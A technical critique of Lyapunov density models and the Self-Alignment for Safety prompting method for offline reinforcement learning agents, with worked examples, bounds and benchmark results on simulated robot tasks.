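From any state where $W$ is at or below a given level, the agent has an action that leads to another such state. The set of these states is therefore control-invariant, meaning the agent can stay in it forever by choosing suitable actions. The dense part of a dataset generally lacks this property, as action 1 shows.

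### The definition and the theorem

An LDM is a continuous function $G(s,a)$ of states and actions that meets two conditions:

$$G(s,a) \ge -\log P(s,a),$$

$$G(s,a) \ge G(f(s,a),a') \quad \text{for at least one next action } a'.$$

The upper inequality ties $G$ to the data by keeping it at or above the energy of the current step. The lower inequality is the Lyapunov condition, which lets the agent continue without increasing $G$.

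Kang and colleagues prove that for any threshold $c$, the set of pairs with $G(s,a) \le -\log c$ is control-invariant and contains only pairs with density of at least $c$. By the Lyapunov condition, for any pair in the set there is a next action whose $G$ is no higher, so choosing such an action at every step keeps all future pairs in the set. Energy never exceeds $G$, so every pair in the set has an energy of at most $-\log c$ and therefore a density of at least $c$.

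Many functions satisfy both conditions, including useless ones. If energy has a maximum, a constant function equal to that maximum qualifies, but it either allows everything or forbids everything. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the LDM that forbids as little as possible:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The maximum picks out the least familiar moment of a future, and the minimum picks the future in which that moment is least bad. Nobody can search all infinite futures directly, but a simple update rule gives the same answer. Writing $E(s,a)$ for the energy, start with $G = E$ and repeatedly apply

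$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{E(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(f(s,a),a')\Big\}.$$

Each update extends the lookahead by one step. If the unfamiliar state is one step after action 1, a single update raises that action's value from 0.69 to 4.61. If it is three steps after, the rise takes three updates. The procedure resembles Q-learning, a standard way of estimating future reward, except that it keeps the worst value along the path instead of adding up rewards.

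An LDM allows more of the dense region when the logged behavior already kept the system under control. Kang and colleagues computed exact LDMs for a simple system whose state spirals outward unless a controller acts on it. When the logged actions were random and centered on zero, the agent could stay at the highest density level only in a tiny area near the origin. When the logs came from a noisy controller that stabilized the system, the LDM allowed most of the dense region.

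### Why planning further ahead does not fix a density check

A planner could instead check the density of every step in its plan. Kang and colleagues show that this can fail for any fixed planning horizon $H$, even if the planner knows the true dynamics and data distribution.

In their example, an agent starts at position 0 on a line and earns one point for each unit it moves to the right. With a horizon of 3, the logs could look like this:

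| Position | Logged actions | Density of each |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | stay | 0.125 |
| −2 and −1 | one step left | 0.125 |
| 0 | one step left, one step right | 0.125 |
| 1 and 2 | one step right | 0.125 |
| 3 | 100 different actions | 0.00125 |

Set the threshold at 0.125. From position 0, a plan of three steps to the right passes every check and earns the most reward, so the agent moves to position 1. Its next three-step plan has to include an action at position 3, where nothing passes. But the logs contain no leftward action at positions 1 or 2, so turning back would be unfamiliar too.

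A horizon of 4 would avoid this trap but would fail if the line were one step longer. Planners of the time commonly looked only 10 or 20 steps ahead, about 1/150 of the full length of a task. The LDM avoids the trap however long the line is. Moving right from 0 has a value of $-\log 0.00125 = 6.68$, far over the limit of 2.08, while moving left has a value of exactly 2.08 because the agent can walk to −3 and stay there.

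Nothing in the example makes position 3 dangerous. It appears in the logs as often as position −3, and its density is low only because the logged behavior there was so varied.

### Learning an LDM from logged data

The exact calculation needs the true density and the true dynamics. Kang and colleagues estimate both from logged transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. They train a flow model, a neural network that estimates densities, to supply the energy $E$. They train a second network to represent $G$ by regression toward the right-hand side of the update rule, using the logged next state in place of $f(s,a)$. Finding the action with the lowest $G$ is hard when actions are continuous, so they train a third network to propose it.

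The second network can itself be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. If it gives an unlogged action too low a value, the minimum in the update rule will select that action and spread the error. The training loss therefore includes a term that pushes $G$ up for actions outside the logs. Kang and colleagues took this term from CQL, the offline method mentioned earlier, and reversed its sign because lower values are better in an LDM, the opposite of CQL.

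They then used the LDM to constrain a planner. At each step, the planner simulates candidate action sequences with a learned dynamics model and discards any that contain a state-action pair with $G(s,a) > -\log c$. It takes the first action of the best remaining sequence, then plans again. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the action that the third network proposes.

The LDM does not depend on the task, so it could also check the actions of a frozen policy. Only separate networks would need training. Kang and colleagues suggest combining LDMs with imitation learning and model-free reinforcement learning, but they tested them only with planners. The theorem also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If friction changes after logging ends, an LDM trained on those logs still describes the system as it was before the change.

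### How learning errors weaken the guarantee

Learned networks have errors, and Kang and colleagues bound their effect. The analysis uses a discount $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies the next step's $G$ in the update rule. If $\hat G_K$ is the learned function after $K$ rounds of regression and $\hat G^\star$ is the exact discounted LDM for the estimated densities, then

$$\|\hat G_K - \hat G^\star\|_P \le \frac{R\,\varepsilon_{\text{ls}}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K \|E - \hat G^\star\|_\infty .$$

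The left side is the average error over the data distribution, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ls}}$ is the largest average fitting error in any one round. The last term shrinks to zero as training continues. $R$, which Kang and colleagues call recoverability, is the largest factor by which any sequence of actions can multiply the data density, starting from any pair in the data.

This definition seems to contain a mistake. The proof needs a limit on how far density can fall along a path, but $R$ as printed limits how far it can rise. Suppose a pair with density 0.5 always leads to one with density 0.001, where the agent then stays. Density never rises from either pair, so $R$ is 1. But an average error of $\varepsilon$ over the data allows an error of $1000\varepsilon$ at the rare pair, and the update rule passes nearly all of it back to the common one. With the ratio inverted, $R$ would be 500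 and the bound would account for this error. $R$ would then play much the same role as the concentrability coefficient, which also compares where an agent may go with where the data is.

Kang and colleagues next ask what density the agent can maintain if its first action passes the learned check. If the density model's error in $\log P$ is at most $\varepsilon_p$, then after enough training there is a sequence of actions for which, at every step $t$,

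$$\log P(s_t,a_t) \ \ge\ \gamma^{-t}\left(\log c - \frac{R\,\varepsilon_{\text{ls}}\,e^{\varepsilon_p}}{c\,(1-\gamma)}\right) - \varepsilon_p .$$

Even with no learning errors, this floor falls over time because a discounted LDM gives less weight to energy further in the future. For a threshold of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the floor is 0.078 after 10 steps, 0.0019 after 100, and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ after 200. If action 1's unfamiliar state were 70 steps away, its energy of 4.61 would count as only 2.28, which is below the limit of 2.30, so the agent could take the action.

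Without a discount the floor stays put, but fitting errors from successive rounds no longer shrink and can pile up indefinitely. Kang and colleagues get an undiscounted bound by assuming that after some number of steps $K_{\text{fin}}$, the system always ends up where energy and LDM value differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon_{\text{fin}}$. This could hold for a system that settles down by itself. The bound is then

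$$\log P(s_t,a_t) \ \ge\ \log c - \frac{(R\,K_{\text{fin}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{ls}} + \varepsilon_{\text{fin}})\,e^{\varepsilon_p}}{c} - \varepsilon_p .$$

The difference can be large. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.1, the fitting error is 0.01, $R$ is 1 and there are no other errors. With a discount of 0.99, the floor has already fallen to about 0.000004 at the next step. Without a discount, the floor is 0.014 at every step if the system settles within 20 steps.

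Both bounds guarantee only that suitable actions exist, and the planner still has to find them. The corresponding bound for a density check needs extra smoothness assumptions and guarantees no minimum density beyond the planning horizon.

### The 2022 experiments

Kang and colleagues tested LDMs on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopper to a target position, landing a lunar lander on a pad, and controlling insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose near a set level. The logs contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. Noisy expert policies generated the hopper and lander data, and a conventional feedback controller generated the glucose data.

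The paper tests the same planner with an LDM constraint, a density check, a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and no constraint. Across five random seeds, the LDM planner did best on all three tasks. The planner with no constraint rarely succeeded, and the other two came in between.

In the hopper task, a loose threshold let the planner exploit errors in its dynamics model, and the hopper fell over. With a moderate threshold, it hopped to the target. With a strict one, it stood still, which the logged experts sometimes did too, but which doesn't accomplish the task. Kang and colleagues chose each method's best threshold by its reward on the task itself, which an operator who can't experiment is unable to do. They also added up each method's rewards over a range of thresholds to see how sensitive it was to the threshold.

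Two details of the setup weaken the comparison. All the planners looked just one step ahead, so the experiments do not show how often a density check with a longer horizon would have sufficed. For the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues also manually assigned a density well below any other in the data to points where a run ended early, for example in a fall. They trained the LDM on these labels, while the density check used the flow model's own estimates. Some of the LDM's advantage on those two tasks may therefore come from information about failures. The glucose task is a cleaner test because it had no such labels.

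### Familiar is not the same as safe

An LDM keeps a learned controller in the region where its predictions are more likely to be reliable, though Kang and colleagues note that even familiar inputs do not guarantee accurate predictions. They distinguish this purpose from that of methods that enforce physical safety constraints. At the fork, for example, a density threshold of 0.5 would allow only the hazardous short route.

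One way to connect familiarity with safety is to train only on safe behavior. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues did this in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023), with a filter that works from camera images. They note that the LDM, unlike most density methods, handles long horizons, but they replace its min-max update with control barrier functions, a related tool for keeping a system inside a set. In a driving simulation, a controller that only drove straight ahead was in collision with the walls 81 percent of the time. The strictest density filter reduced this to 8.8 percent. The new filter reduced it to 1.6 percent and changed the controller's actions much less than the density filter did. But the training conditions hold only at sampled points, so the filter isn't guaranteed to keep the system inside the set.

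Another option is to give the filter information about known failures as well. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Filter | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 28% |
| Avoids known failures only | 30% |
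| Avoids known failures and unfamiliar situations | 20% |

The combined filter also raised the timeout rate to 8 percent, from 1 percent with no filter. This filter measured familiarity by how much several predictors disagreed. A version that used estimated density instead failed 24 percent of the time.

Seo and colleagues also found that a world model may wrongly predict a familiar-looking next state when an action is unfamiliar, which is a problem for any method that checks predicted futures. In a simulated car, a filter based on the density of predicted states alone detected only 56 percent of unsafe states. Including the action in the density estimate, as an LDM does, raised this to 87 percent.

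Recent robotics work uses related ideas at test time. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses a dynamics model to keep predicted states close to expert demonstrations. *GUARD* (2026) steers a frozen robot policy with a value function that sums penalties for unfamiliar states. In a sum, many familiar steps can make up for one very unfamiliar step. An LDM does not allow this because it considers only the least familiar step.

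For SAS, Han and colleagues return to the min-max formula, but they replace the data density with an occupancy measure estimated from imagined runs and subtract the energy of the current step.

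## Self-Alignment for Safety: prompting the agent with its own imagined trajectories

A Decision Transformer reads its recent history and outputs one action. It makes no plans for a method like Kang and colleagues' LDM to reject, so SAS works on the history instead. Before the episode begins, the agent generates several imagined runs from its first state. The program uses a scoring rule to pick one and places a few steps from it in front of the real history. This is meant to make the agent carry on in the same manner, much as a language model continues in the style of the examples in its prompt.

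### A transformer that also predicts states

An ordinary Decision Transformer predicts actions but not the states that follow, so it cannot generate an imagined run. Han and colleagues add a world model based on a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder network that compresses data into a short random code and a decoder network that rebuilds data from such a code. In SAS, the transformer supplies the code, $z_t$, and the decoder turns it into a prediction of the next state. The program appends that state to the history, the transformer picks another action, and the process repeats until the imagined run is long enough.

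The same code also helps to choose the action. Han and colleagues describe the network as a policy with two levels:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{z_t} \pi^{\text{high}}(z_t \mid s_t, z_{t-1})\; \pi^{\text{low}}(a_t \mid s_t, z_t).$$

The high level picks a skill $z_t$, which for a driving robot might be "swing wide around the obstacle", and the low level turns the skill and the state into a motor command. The high level is the transformer's feed-forward layer, and the low level is a final linear layer that takes both the state and the skill as input. These names are an interpretation of fairly standard parts, and the architecture doesn't force $z_t$ to represent anything a person would recognize as a skill.

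The base agent can be a Decision Transformer (DT) or a CDT. Han and colleagues train the world model as part of the agent, so SAS cannot be used unmodified with an already trained DT that lacks a decoder. Training a separate world model alongside the frozen policy might work, but they tested only agents with a built-in decoder.

The design adds only a linear layer and the decoder to the DT, and neither predicts rewards. A DT normally subtracts each reward from its target return, and a CDT also subtracts each cost from its budget. It is therefore unclear what the agent uses in place of these numbers when it imagines a trajectory.

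### Familiarity according to the agent itself

SAS scores imagined runs by energy, as an LDM does, but it measures familiarity by how often the agent would visit a state-action pair if its world model were correct, rather than by the pair's density in the logs. The energy is $E(s,a) = -\log \hat\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$, where $\hat\rho^{\pi}$ is the agent's occupancy measure with the world model in place of the real environment. The two measures agree when the agent copies the logs faithfully and the world model is accurate. But when the agent has learned a bad behavior, the states that behavior leads to will have low energy because the agent visits them often.

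By default, Han and colleagues compute the energy over three time steps. If this means that the discounted sum in the occupancy measure stops after three terms, it keeps only 3 percent of the total weight at a discount of 0.99, and the energy describes little beyond the immediate future.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm has two loops. The first looks for a run that avoids very unfamiliar steps, and the second uses a piece of that run to generate more runs.

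1. From the first real state, imagine $N$ runs.
2. Compute the energy at every step of each run, and note the highest value and where it occurs.
3. Keep the run whose highest energy is lowest.
4. Cut out the $K$ steps that end at that run's highest-energy step. They form a provisional prompt.
5. Put the provisional prompt in front of the first real state, and imagine $M$ more runs.
6. In each new run, count the steps that satisfy a "descent" condition, and keep the run with the highest count.
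7. Cut out the $K$ steps that end at the new run's highest-energy step. They form the final prompt.

The agent then starts to act, with the final prompt placed before the first real state. By default, the agent imagines five runs in each loop, ten in total, to produce a prompt of five state-action pairs. Han and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation. If each imagined run were as long as the real episode, imagining would take ten times as many passes through the network as acting.

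The first loop is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose the agent imagines three runs of three steps each, with these energies:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The algorithm keeps run 2, although it has the highest average energy of the three. Run 3 is much more familiar on average, but it passes through one moment that is less familiar than any in run 2. The algorithm is applying the LDM's min-max rule to a handful of sampled futures instead of all possible ones.

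With a prompt length of 2, the algorithm then uses steps 1 and 2 of run 2, which have energies of 2.0 and 2.5, as the prompt. The paper's poster calls this the "safest segment", but it ends at the run's least familiar step. The segment stops before the run returns to familiar ground, so it doesn't fully show the agent how a good run handles its hardest moment, which would be one reason to choose it. The algorithm also doesn't specify what to do when energy peaks too early in the run to fill the prompt, as it would here with the default length of 5.

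The prompt also creates a sequence unlike those in training. A DT trains on consecutive steps from single runs, but under SAS its input contains five steps that lead away from the start and then jumps back to the start. Logged runs would rarely contain such a jump.

Han and colleagues motivate SAS by the gap between training data and real environments, but the algorithm takes only the first state from the real environment. If the floor has become slippery since logging ended but the first state looks the same, the world model still predicts normal grip, and the agent gets the same kind of prompt as it would on a dry floor. SAS can change which learned behaviors the agent uses, but the prompt contains no information about a change that isn't visible in the first state.

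In the fork example, the common behavior is the dangerous one, so the selection rule can make the agent less safe. An agent that copies the logs takes the short route 60 percent of the time, so that route has an energy of $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$, compared with 0.92 for the long route. The probability that at least one of five imagined runs takes the short route is 99 percent, and in that case the first loop selects a short run. If the agent then imitates its prompt, its expected cost rises from 0.30 to about 0.50.

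### What the descent condition rewards

The second loop depends on a function that Han and colleagues call $G_{\text{SAS}}$:

$$G_{\text{SAS}}(s_t,a_t) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t'} E\big(s_{t'},\pi(s_{t'})\big) - E(s_t,a_t).$$

The first term is a worst-case energy, as in an LDM. Subtracting the current energy makes the function zero at a resting point, which the textbook definition of a Lyapunov function requires. Two conditions then apply at each step:

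$$\mathcal{U}_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ G_{\text{SAS}}(s_t,a_t) > 0, \qquad \mathcal{V}_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ G_{\text{SAS}}(s_t,a_t) \ge G_{\text{SAS}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

The second loop counts the steps where $\mathcal{V}_t = 1$.

The formula can be read in two ways, because the first term could be one fixed number or could depend on where the agent is. In the proof of their safety bound, Han and colleagues fix it at the lowest peak among the $N$ imagined runs, which is 2.5 in the example. The run that the algorithm kept then has these values:

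| Step | Energy | Highest energy from here on | $G_{\text{SAS}}$ with the first term fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

From step 1 to step 2, $G_{\text{SAS}}$ falls, so the descent condition holds, yet the agent has moved somewhere less familiar. From step 2 to step 3, the agent returns toward familiar ground and the condition fails. This is true in general. When the first term is fixed, it cancels out of the comparison, and

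$$G_{\text{SAS}}(s_t,a_t) - G_{\text{SAS}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) = E(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - E(s_t,a_t).$$

So "descent" means that the energy rises or stays the same. Given a run with energies 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.4 and the same run in reverse, the second loop would count three descents in the original and none in the reversed run, so it would choose the run whose steps become less familiar. The resting point is also odd, because the function reaches zero at the least familiar step of the best run, whereas a marble comes to rest at the bottom of its bowl.

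In the other reading, the first term is the worst energy the agent must meet from its current position, as in an LDM. $G_{\text{SAS}}$ then measures how much worse the energy will get, so low values are good. A map on the poster by Han and colleagues fits this reading, since it marks the highest 5 percent of values as invalid and the lowest 10 percent as the safest region. This reading gives the following results for the two actions from the LDM example and a third that is very unfamiliar from the start.

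| Action | Energy now | LDM value | $G_{\text{SAS}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |

This version correctly prefers action 2 to action 1, but it prefers action 3 to both, because an agent already in the least familiar place cannot move anywhere less familiar. The descent count also becomes much less informative, because the run with rising energies and its reverse now tie at three descents each.

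Under either reading, $G_{\text{SAS}}$ lacks the property that the LDM theorem depends on. Kang and colleagues require $G$ to be at least as large as the current energy, so a low value of $G$ guarantees a familiar action. Subtracting the current energy removes that guarantee, so their proof that an agent can stay in the dense region doesn't carry over to $G_{\text{SAS}}$.

The poster also defines the safe set as the state-action pairs with $G_{\text{SAS}} \le 0$, which conflicts with the requirement in $\mathcal{U}_t$ that $G_{\text{SAS}} > 0$. A run that passes the $\mathcal{U}_t$ check at every step therefore lies entirely outside the set that the poster calls safe. With the first term fixed at 2.5, the inequality in $\mathcal{U}_t$ is the sensible one because it accepts energies below 2.5. The printed safe set would contain only energies of 2.5 or more.

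These could be errors of notation, since changing only the sign would make the method count the steps where energy falls, which would do what the text describes. In Han and colleagues' tests, adding the second loop lowered cost, which would be a little surprising if the loop favored unfamiliar states. But the formulas as printed don't favor familiar states, so anyone who reimplements SAS from them should check the sign first. The first loop doesn't have this problem because it uses the energies directly.

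### Theorem 2: counting the checks a run passes

Han and colleagues connect their two conditions to probability in the paper's Theorem 2, which the poster numbers as Theorem 1. It states that, up to an additive constant, $G_{\text{SAS}}$ is equivalent to

$$\max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(\mathcal{U}_t = \mathcal{V}_t = 1 \,\big|\, \tau\big).$$

The idea comes from control as inference. We suppose we have observed that every step went well and look for the trajectory that makes this observation most likely, rather than for the actions that earn the most reward. Here "went well" means that both conditions hold. Checking for safety then becomes a search for the most likely trajectory, which suits a transformer that generates trajectories.

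The proof needs a probability for each observation, and Han and colleagues choose these probabilities themselves. They make the probability of $\mathcal{U}_t = 1$ proportional to $e$ when the condition holds and to 1 when it doesn't, and they do the same for $\mathcal{V}_t$. Since $\log e = 1$ and $\log 1 = 0$, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is, apart from constants, the number of conditions it satisfies.

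This result is narrower than the theorem's wording suggests. $G_{\text{SAS}}$ assigns a value to each state-action pair, whereas the log-likelihood scores a whole trajectory and ignores how badly a step fails. In the example with the first term fixed at 2.5, all three runs get 3 points because each has a positive $G_{\text{SAS}}$ at steps 1 and 3 and satisfies the descent condition once. Their likelihoods are therefore equal, even though their highest energies are 4.0, 2.5 and 3.0.

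The algorithm's first loop compares the peaks instead of counting checks. That is probably better for safety, but it means the loop does not maximize the quantity in the theorem. The second loop comes closer, although it counts only the $\mathcal{V}_t$ checks. A trajectory that passed every check would satisfy the printed Lyapunov conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that such a trajectory exists, or that five samples would include it. A separate theorem in the paper bounds the chance that the selected run leaves the safe set.

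### Prompting as inference about skills

A well-chosen prompt helps only if the agent responds to it in the right way. For this step, Han and colleagues rely on a theory of how language models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argue that because a training document usually sticks to one subject, a model that infers the subject early will predict the rest better. On their account, a model given a prompt infers what the examples have in common in the same way and continues accordingly.

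In SAS, the imagined steps take the place of the examples, and the hidden subject becomes a high-level policy $\theta$, which is a way of choosing skills. Let $\theta^{*}$ be the high-level policy that produced the prompt. After reading a prompt of $K$ steps, an ideal Bayesian agent gives each candidate $\theta$ a weight proportional to

$$p(\theta)\, e^{K r_K(\theta)}, \qquad r_K(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}, s_1 \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt}, s_1 \mid \theta^{*})}.$$

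Here $p(\theta)$ is the weight on $\theta$ before the agent reads the prompt, and $r_K$ compares how well $\theta$ and $\theta^{*}$ explain an average step of the prompt, with negative values meaning that $\theta$ explains it worse. The argument depends on an assumption called distinguishability: for every $\theta$ other than $\theta^{*}$, $r_K$ approaches a negative number as the prompt grows. The weight on every other $\theta$ then shrinks to zero, and the agent acts according to $\theta^{*}$ alone.

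Suppose an agent has learned a cautious and a hasty way of driving, with starting weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and its prompt shows cautious driving. If the average step of the prompt is about 10 percent less likely under hasty driving than under cautious driving, so that $r_K = -0.1$, a prompt of 5 steps raises the weight on cautious driving from 0.40 to 0.52, and reaching 0.99 would take 50 steps. The theory's conclusion applies to infinitely long prompts, but the default prompt in SAS has five steps. Five steps are enough only if the two ways of driving differ greatly within the first few moves.

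Distinguishability can also fail completely when two high-level policies behave identically in open space and differ only next to a hazard. The agent then can't tell from a prompt recorded in open space which policy it should follow. The algorithm cuts at the least familiar step, which may help if policies differ most at unfamiliar steps, but Han and colleagues don't make this argument.

The inference also recovers whichever policy produced the prompt, safe or not. Han and colleagues label $\theta^{*}$ the safe reference policy, but the Bayesian argument doesn't show that it is safe. Its safety depends on the selection rule, which has the sign problem described above, and on the assumption that familiar behavior is safe. At the fork, if the prompt showed the hazardous short route, perfect inference would make the robot take that route every time.

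The theory may fit this setting because each run in DSRL came from one policy, and the policies were trained under different cost budgets. The early steps of a run therefore indicate how cautious the rest will be, and a transformer that uses this information will predict the logged actions better. If a single policy had produced all the logs, the agent would have little to infer.

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether trained transformers actually perform Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset on which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, did learn from their prompts. The order of the examples affected the results, and in some cases the model did better with no examples. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work in which transformers closely imitated an ideal Bayesian predictor. But *AutoElicit* (2024)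 cites evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of its data doesn't matter.

The martingale property describes what happens when a Bayesian predictor is conditioned on its own output. If the predictor gives a coin a 60 percent chance of heads and is then given flips sampled from its own predictions, its later predictions must still average 60 percent. In the same way, a randomly chosen imagined run would not change an ideal Bayesian agent's average behavior, so any improvement from SAS would have to come from how the run is selected. A real transformer's behavior might also change simply because the extra steps disturb it. A random imagined prompt is therefore the right control for SAS, and Han and colleagues included one.

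The symbol $\theta$ also has two roles in the paper. In the architecture, it stands for the frozen weights of the feed-forward layer, but in the Bayesian formula it stands for an unknown that the agent infers from the prompt. These roles are compatible if a single set of frozen weights can imitate many high-level policies and the prompt selects among them. This is a reasonable hypothesis about a trained network, but the derivation assumes it. One test would be to check whether prompts from cautious and hasty runs lead to different values of $z_t$ in the same state, and whether the agent then drives accordingly.

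### How long the prompt lasts

Algorithm 1 generates its prompt once, from the first state of the episode, and never renews it. Han and colleagues give the DT a context of 20 steps, and episodes in their Safety Gymnasium tasks last up to 1,000. An ordinary DT drops its oldest steps when the context is full. If SAS does the same, the first step of the five-step prompt drops out at step 16 of the episode, and by step 20 the agent is reading only real steps. The prompt would be visible for only 2 percent of a 1,000-step episode. The CDT has a context of 300 steps, so its prompt would last for nearly a third of such an episode.

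A prompt could still affect the agent's behavior after dropping out of the context. If it makes the agent drive cautiously at first, the context fills with cautious driving, and the agent may keep driving that way because its own recent steps now serve as the example. The Bayesian account predicts this persistence. But the effect could also fade as the agent meets new situations. In a Goal task, for instance, a better route to the first target does little to help the agent reach the tenth safely.

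A program could avoid the problem by always keeping the prompt at the front of the context. This would take up five of the DT's 20 steps, leaving 15 for real history. The program could also rerun the algorithm from the current state every few steps, which would take ten more imagined runs each time. Han and colleagues also tried joining five prompts together. At five steps each, these would total 25 steps, which is more than the DT's whole context. In that test, either the context was longer than 20 steps or the agent never received part of its prompt.

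## What the Self-Alignment for Safety experiments found

Han and colleagues tested SAS, which prompts a frozen agent with selected pieces of its own imagined runs, mainly on 12 Safety Gymnasium tasks. In these, a simple point robot or a car performs the Goal, Push and Button tasks at two levels of difficulty. Scoring follows the DSRL benchmark, with its usual three cost budgets, 20 episodes and three random seeds. They also tested SAS on four Circle tasks, eight tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, and simulated walking robots in MuJoCo. The MuJoCo data has no cost labels, so a failure there is an episode that ends early, typically in a fall.

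### Results on the 12 main tasks

| Agent | Average reward | Average normalized cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.389 | 1.18 | 3 |
| CDT with SAS | 0.392 | 0.895 | 9 |
| DT | 0.374 | 1.24 | 4 |
| DT with SAS | 0.40 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Cloning all runs | 0.23 | 1.06 | 6 |
| Cloning safe runs only | 0.15 | 0.60 | 11 |

With SAS, CDT's average cost fell by about a quarter and its average reward hardly changed. This is the paper's best result for SAS, and it would be useful to an operator who can't retrain the agent. Cloning only the safe runs was even safer, but it earned less than half as much reward.

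The improvement was uneven. CDT with SAS still exceeded the budget on PointGoal1, PointButton1 and CarButton2. Cost rose on PointGoal1 (from 1.12 to 1.27), PointPush1 and CarPush1, though the last two stayed well within budget. On three of the nine tasks where the agent met the budget, the cost was 0.98, so those agents probably exceed the tightest budget.

The CDT comparison also lacks a proper control. Han and colleagues seem to have copied their costs for plain CDT from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, since the two sets match to two decimals on all 24 tasks. CDT with SAS is a new, separately trained network with a world model attached. Some of the drop in cost from 1.18 to 0.895 could therefore come from the new network or its training, and only running that network without a prompt would show how much.

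The DT comparison is better in this respect, because the benchmark has no DT scores to copy. SAS lowered DT's cost on 11 of the 12 tasks, by 17 percent on average, but brought only one more task within budget. DT doesn't take the budget as an input, so we can convert its scores back into raw cost. Its average score over the three budgets fell from 1.24 to 1.03 with SAS, which corresponds to a drop in cost from about 43 to about 35 per episode, still nearly twice the tightest budget of 20.

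The table includes one correction. Han and colleagues report a cost of 10.5 for cloning all runs on PointButton1, but this is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point, since Liu and colleagues report 1.05 and Chemingui and colleagues report 1.06. The error raises the average cost of cloning from 1.06 to 1.85, which makes the baseline look much more dangerous than it is. With the correction, DT with SAS is about as safe as cloning all runs and earns considerably more reward.

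### Circle tasks and Bullet Safety Gym

CDT exceeded the cost budget on three of the four Circle tasks in Safety Gymnasium, but met it on all four when combined with SAS. On CarCircle2, adding SAS reduced the cost from 2.53 to 0.62 and the reward from 0.66 to 0.56.

In Bullet Safety Gym, the safety gains came at a high price.

| Task | CDT: reward | CDT: cost | CDT with SAS: reward | CDT with SAS: cost |
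|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.39 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| DroneRun | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| AntRun | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| CarCircle | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| DroneCircle | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| AntCircle | 0.54 | 1.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Reward fell on all eight tasks, and the average halved from 0.68 to 0.34. CDT was already within budget on five of them, so by the benchmark's standard the lost reward brought no benefit there. On DroneRun, reward fell by nearly half and cost stayed the same. Cloning only the safe runs does better on average in this suite, with a reward of 0.52 at a cost of 0.82.

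Han and colleagues state on their project page that SAS cuts cost and failure by up to a factor of two "while maintaining or improving return". This fairly describes the averages on the 12 main tasks, but not the results on Bullet Safety Gym. The reward of 0.04 on BallRun suggests that the ball barely moved, in which case it would rarely break a safety rule.

The paper gives a second set of scores for the same agent when comparing it with another method, and the two sets differ on five of the eight tasks. For example, the cost on CarCircle is 0.22 in one set and 0.75 in the other. Both sets are within budget on every task and show the large losses of reward, so the overall finding doesn't change.

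DT with SAS exceeded the budget on all 12 of these additional tasks. The paper has no scores for plain DT on them, so we can't tell whether the prompt helped.

### How much the choice of prompt matters

As controls, Han and colleagues gave DT two other kinds of prompt on the 12 main tasks. One came from a randomly chosen run. The other came from the run with the highest peak energy, which is the opposite of what SAS selects. They report the results task by task, and averaging them gives the following:

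| Prompt given to DT | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes with any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 1.24 | 89% |
| Random run | 0.392 | 1.13 | 90% |
| Run with the highest peak energy | 0.375 | 1.17 | 88% |
| SAS | 0.401 | 1.03 | 87% |

A random prompt achieves 56 percent of SAS's cost reduction, and even the prompt chosen to be unfamiliar achieves more than a third. If the theory behind SAS fully explained these results, a random prompt should have little effect on average and the unfamiliar one should increase cost.

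The PointGoal2 task has a large influence on these averages. Plain DT has a cost of 2.63 on it, and every kind of prompt lowers that cost substantially. Without PointGoal2, the random prompt's share of the reduction drops from 56 to 35 percent.

There is also good evidence that selection lowers cost. SAS had a lower cost than the random prompt on 11 of the 12 tasks, and a lower cost than the highest-energy prompt on 11. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which for DT with SAS has a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.26 depending on the task. But if selection made no difference, a lower cost on 11 of 12 tasks would be unlikely. Selection probably has a real but modest effect, reducing average cost by about 0.09.

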